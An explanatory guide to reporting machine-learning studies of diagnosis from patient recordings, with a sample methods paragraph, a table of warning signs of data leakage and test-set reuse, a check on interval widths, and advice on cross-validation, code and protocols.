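> We made 50 recordings of each of 200 patients at two clinics. Eighty patients had the disease. We assigned each patient, with all their recordings, to one set at random within each combination of clinic and diagnosis. The training set had 120 patients (48 with the disease), and the validation and test sets had 40 each (16 with the disease in each set). We fitted all preprocessing on the training patients. We could not recruit more patients, and expected 40 test patients to give an interval of about ±11 percentage points at an accuracy of 85 per cent. We trained each network for at most 100 epochs and calculated the loss on the validation patients after every epoch. We stopped after 15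 epochs without an improvement and restored the checkpoint with the lowest loss. We tried 12 configurations with three random seeds each, and kept the run with the lowest validation loss of all 36. For each patient, we averaged the predicted probabilities from the 50 recordings and diagnosed the disease if the average was at least 0.5. We scored the test patients once, on 3 March 2026, after fixing the model and the threshold. The model classified 34 of the 40 correctly (85 per cent; 95 per cent Wilson interval 71 to 93), including 12 of the 16 with the disease (75 per cent; 51 to 90) and 22 of the 24 without it (92 per cent; 74 to 98).

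Readers need the number of events as well as the number of patients. The overall accuracy is 85 per cent, but the results for each diagnosis are compatible with a model that misses almost half of the people with the disease.

The description also shows that the researchers may have compared up to 3,600 checkpoints on the same 40 validation patients, so only the test score is a fair estimate of the model's performance.

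Each detail would help a reader notice a particular error:

| Detail | Warning sign in a paper | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in each set, and the unit of splitting | The sets add up to more patients than the study recruited | The same patients are in several sets |
| Events in each set | The paper gives an AUC but not the number of test patients with the disease | The AUC may rest on a handful of patients |
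| Interval method | 85 per cent, ±1.6 points, from 40 patients | The authors counted recordings as patients |
| Monitored score and its source | "We stopped when the loss on the held-out patients stopped falling", with only one held-out set | The same patients decided when to stop and supplied the score |
| Checkpoint rule | "We report the accuracy of the best epoch" | The authors may have picked the epoch by its test score |
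| Patience and maximum epochs | Different training lengths for different models, without a reason | The authors may have chosen the lengths by test score |
| Seeds and configurations | One score from many runs, without a rule for choosing it | The score may be the luckiest of many |
| First use of the test set | The authors changed the features after seeing the test results | The test patients became validation patients |

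If the validation and test sets are separate, readers need the patience and the maximum number of epochs mainly to repeat the study.

A reader can sometimes detect a wrong interval even if the authors do not explain their method. For an accuracy p and an interval of ±h, the usual formula implies a sample size of

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 ÷ h)²

With p = 0.85 and h = 0.016, n is about 1,900, which is close to the 2,000 test recordings and far from the 40 test patients. With h = 0.11, n is about 40. The calculation is only approximate for methods such as the Wilson interval, and it does not work for the AUC.

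### When the study uses cross-validation

Researchers who use nested cross-validation should report the numbers of outer and inner folds, and state that all of a patient's recordings stayed in the same fold at both levels. They should also state that they chose the settings and the stopping point without using the outer fold on which they scored the model. If they repeated the procedure with new random folds, they should report every repetition and explain how they calculated the interval.

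Studies that report a cross-validated score also need to explain how they trained the final model, including how they chose the number of epochs, and state that the score is not a test of that model.

### Evidence beyond the text

Readers can use released code to resolve details that a paper leaves unclear, as happened with the slice-level split in Hon and Khan's Alzheimer's study. Tejani and colleagues suggest documenting the training with a short script, and ask authors who share data to also share how they divided it into sets. With a list of the patient identifiers in each set, another team can check for overlap in minutes.

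However, code usually shows only the final analysis, not the discarded runs or the earlier times the researchers scored the model on the test patients. TRIPOD+AI's items on whether a study had a protocol and was registered are therefore useful. A protocol dated before the first test lets readers compare the planned model, score and stopping rule with the reported ones, but it cannot prove that nobody looked at the test results early. The researchers can offer better evidence if a colleague outside the team holds the test patients' diagnoses, scores the model's predictions and records every request for a score.
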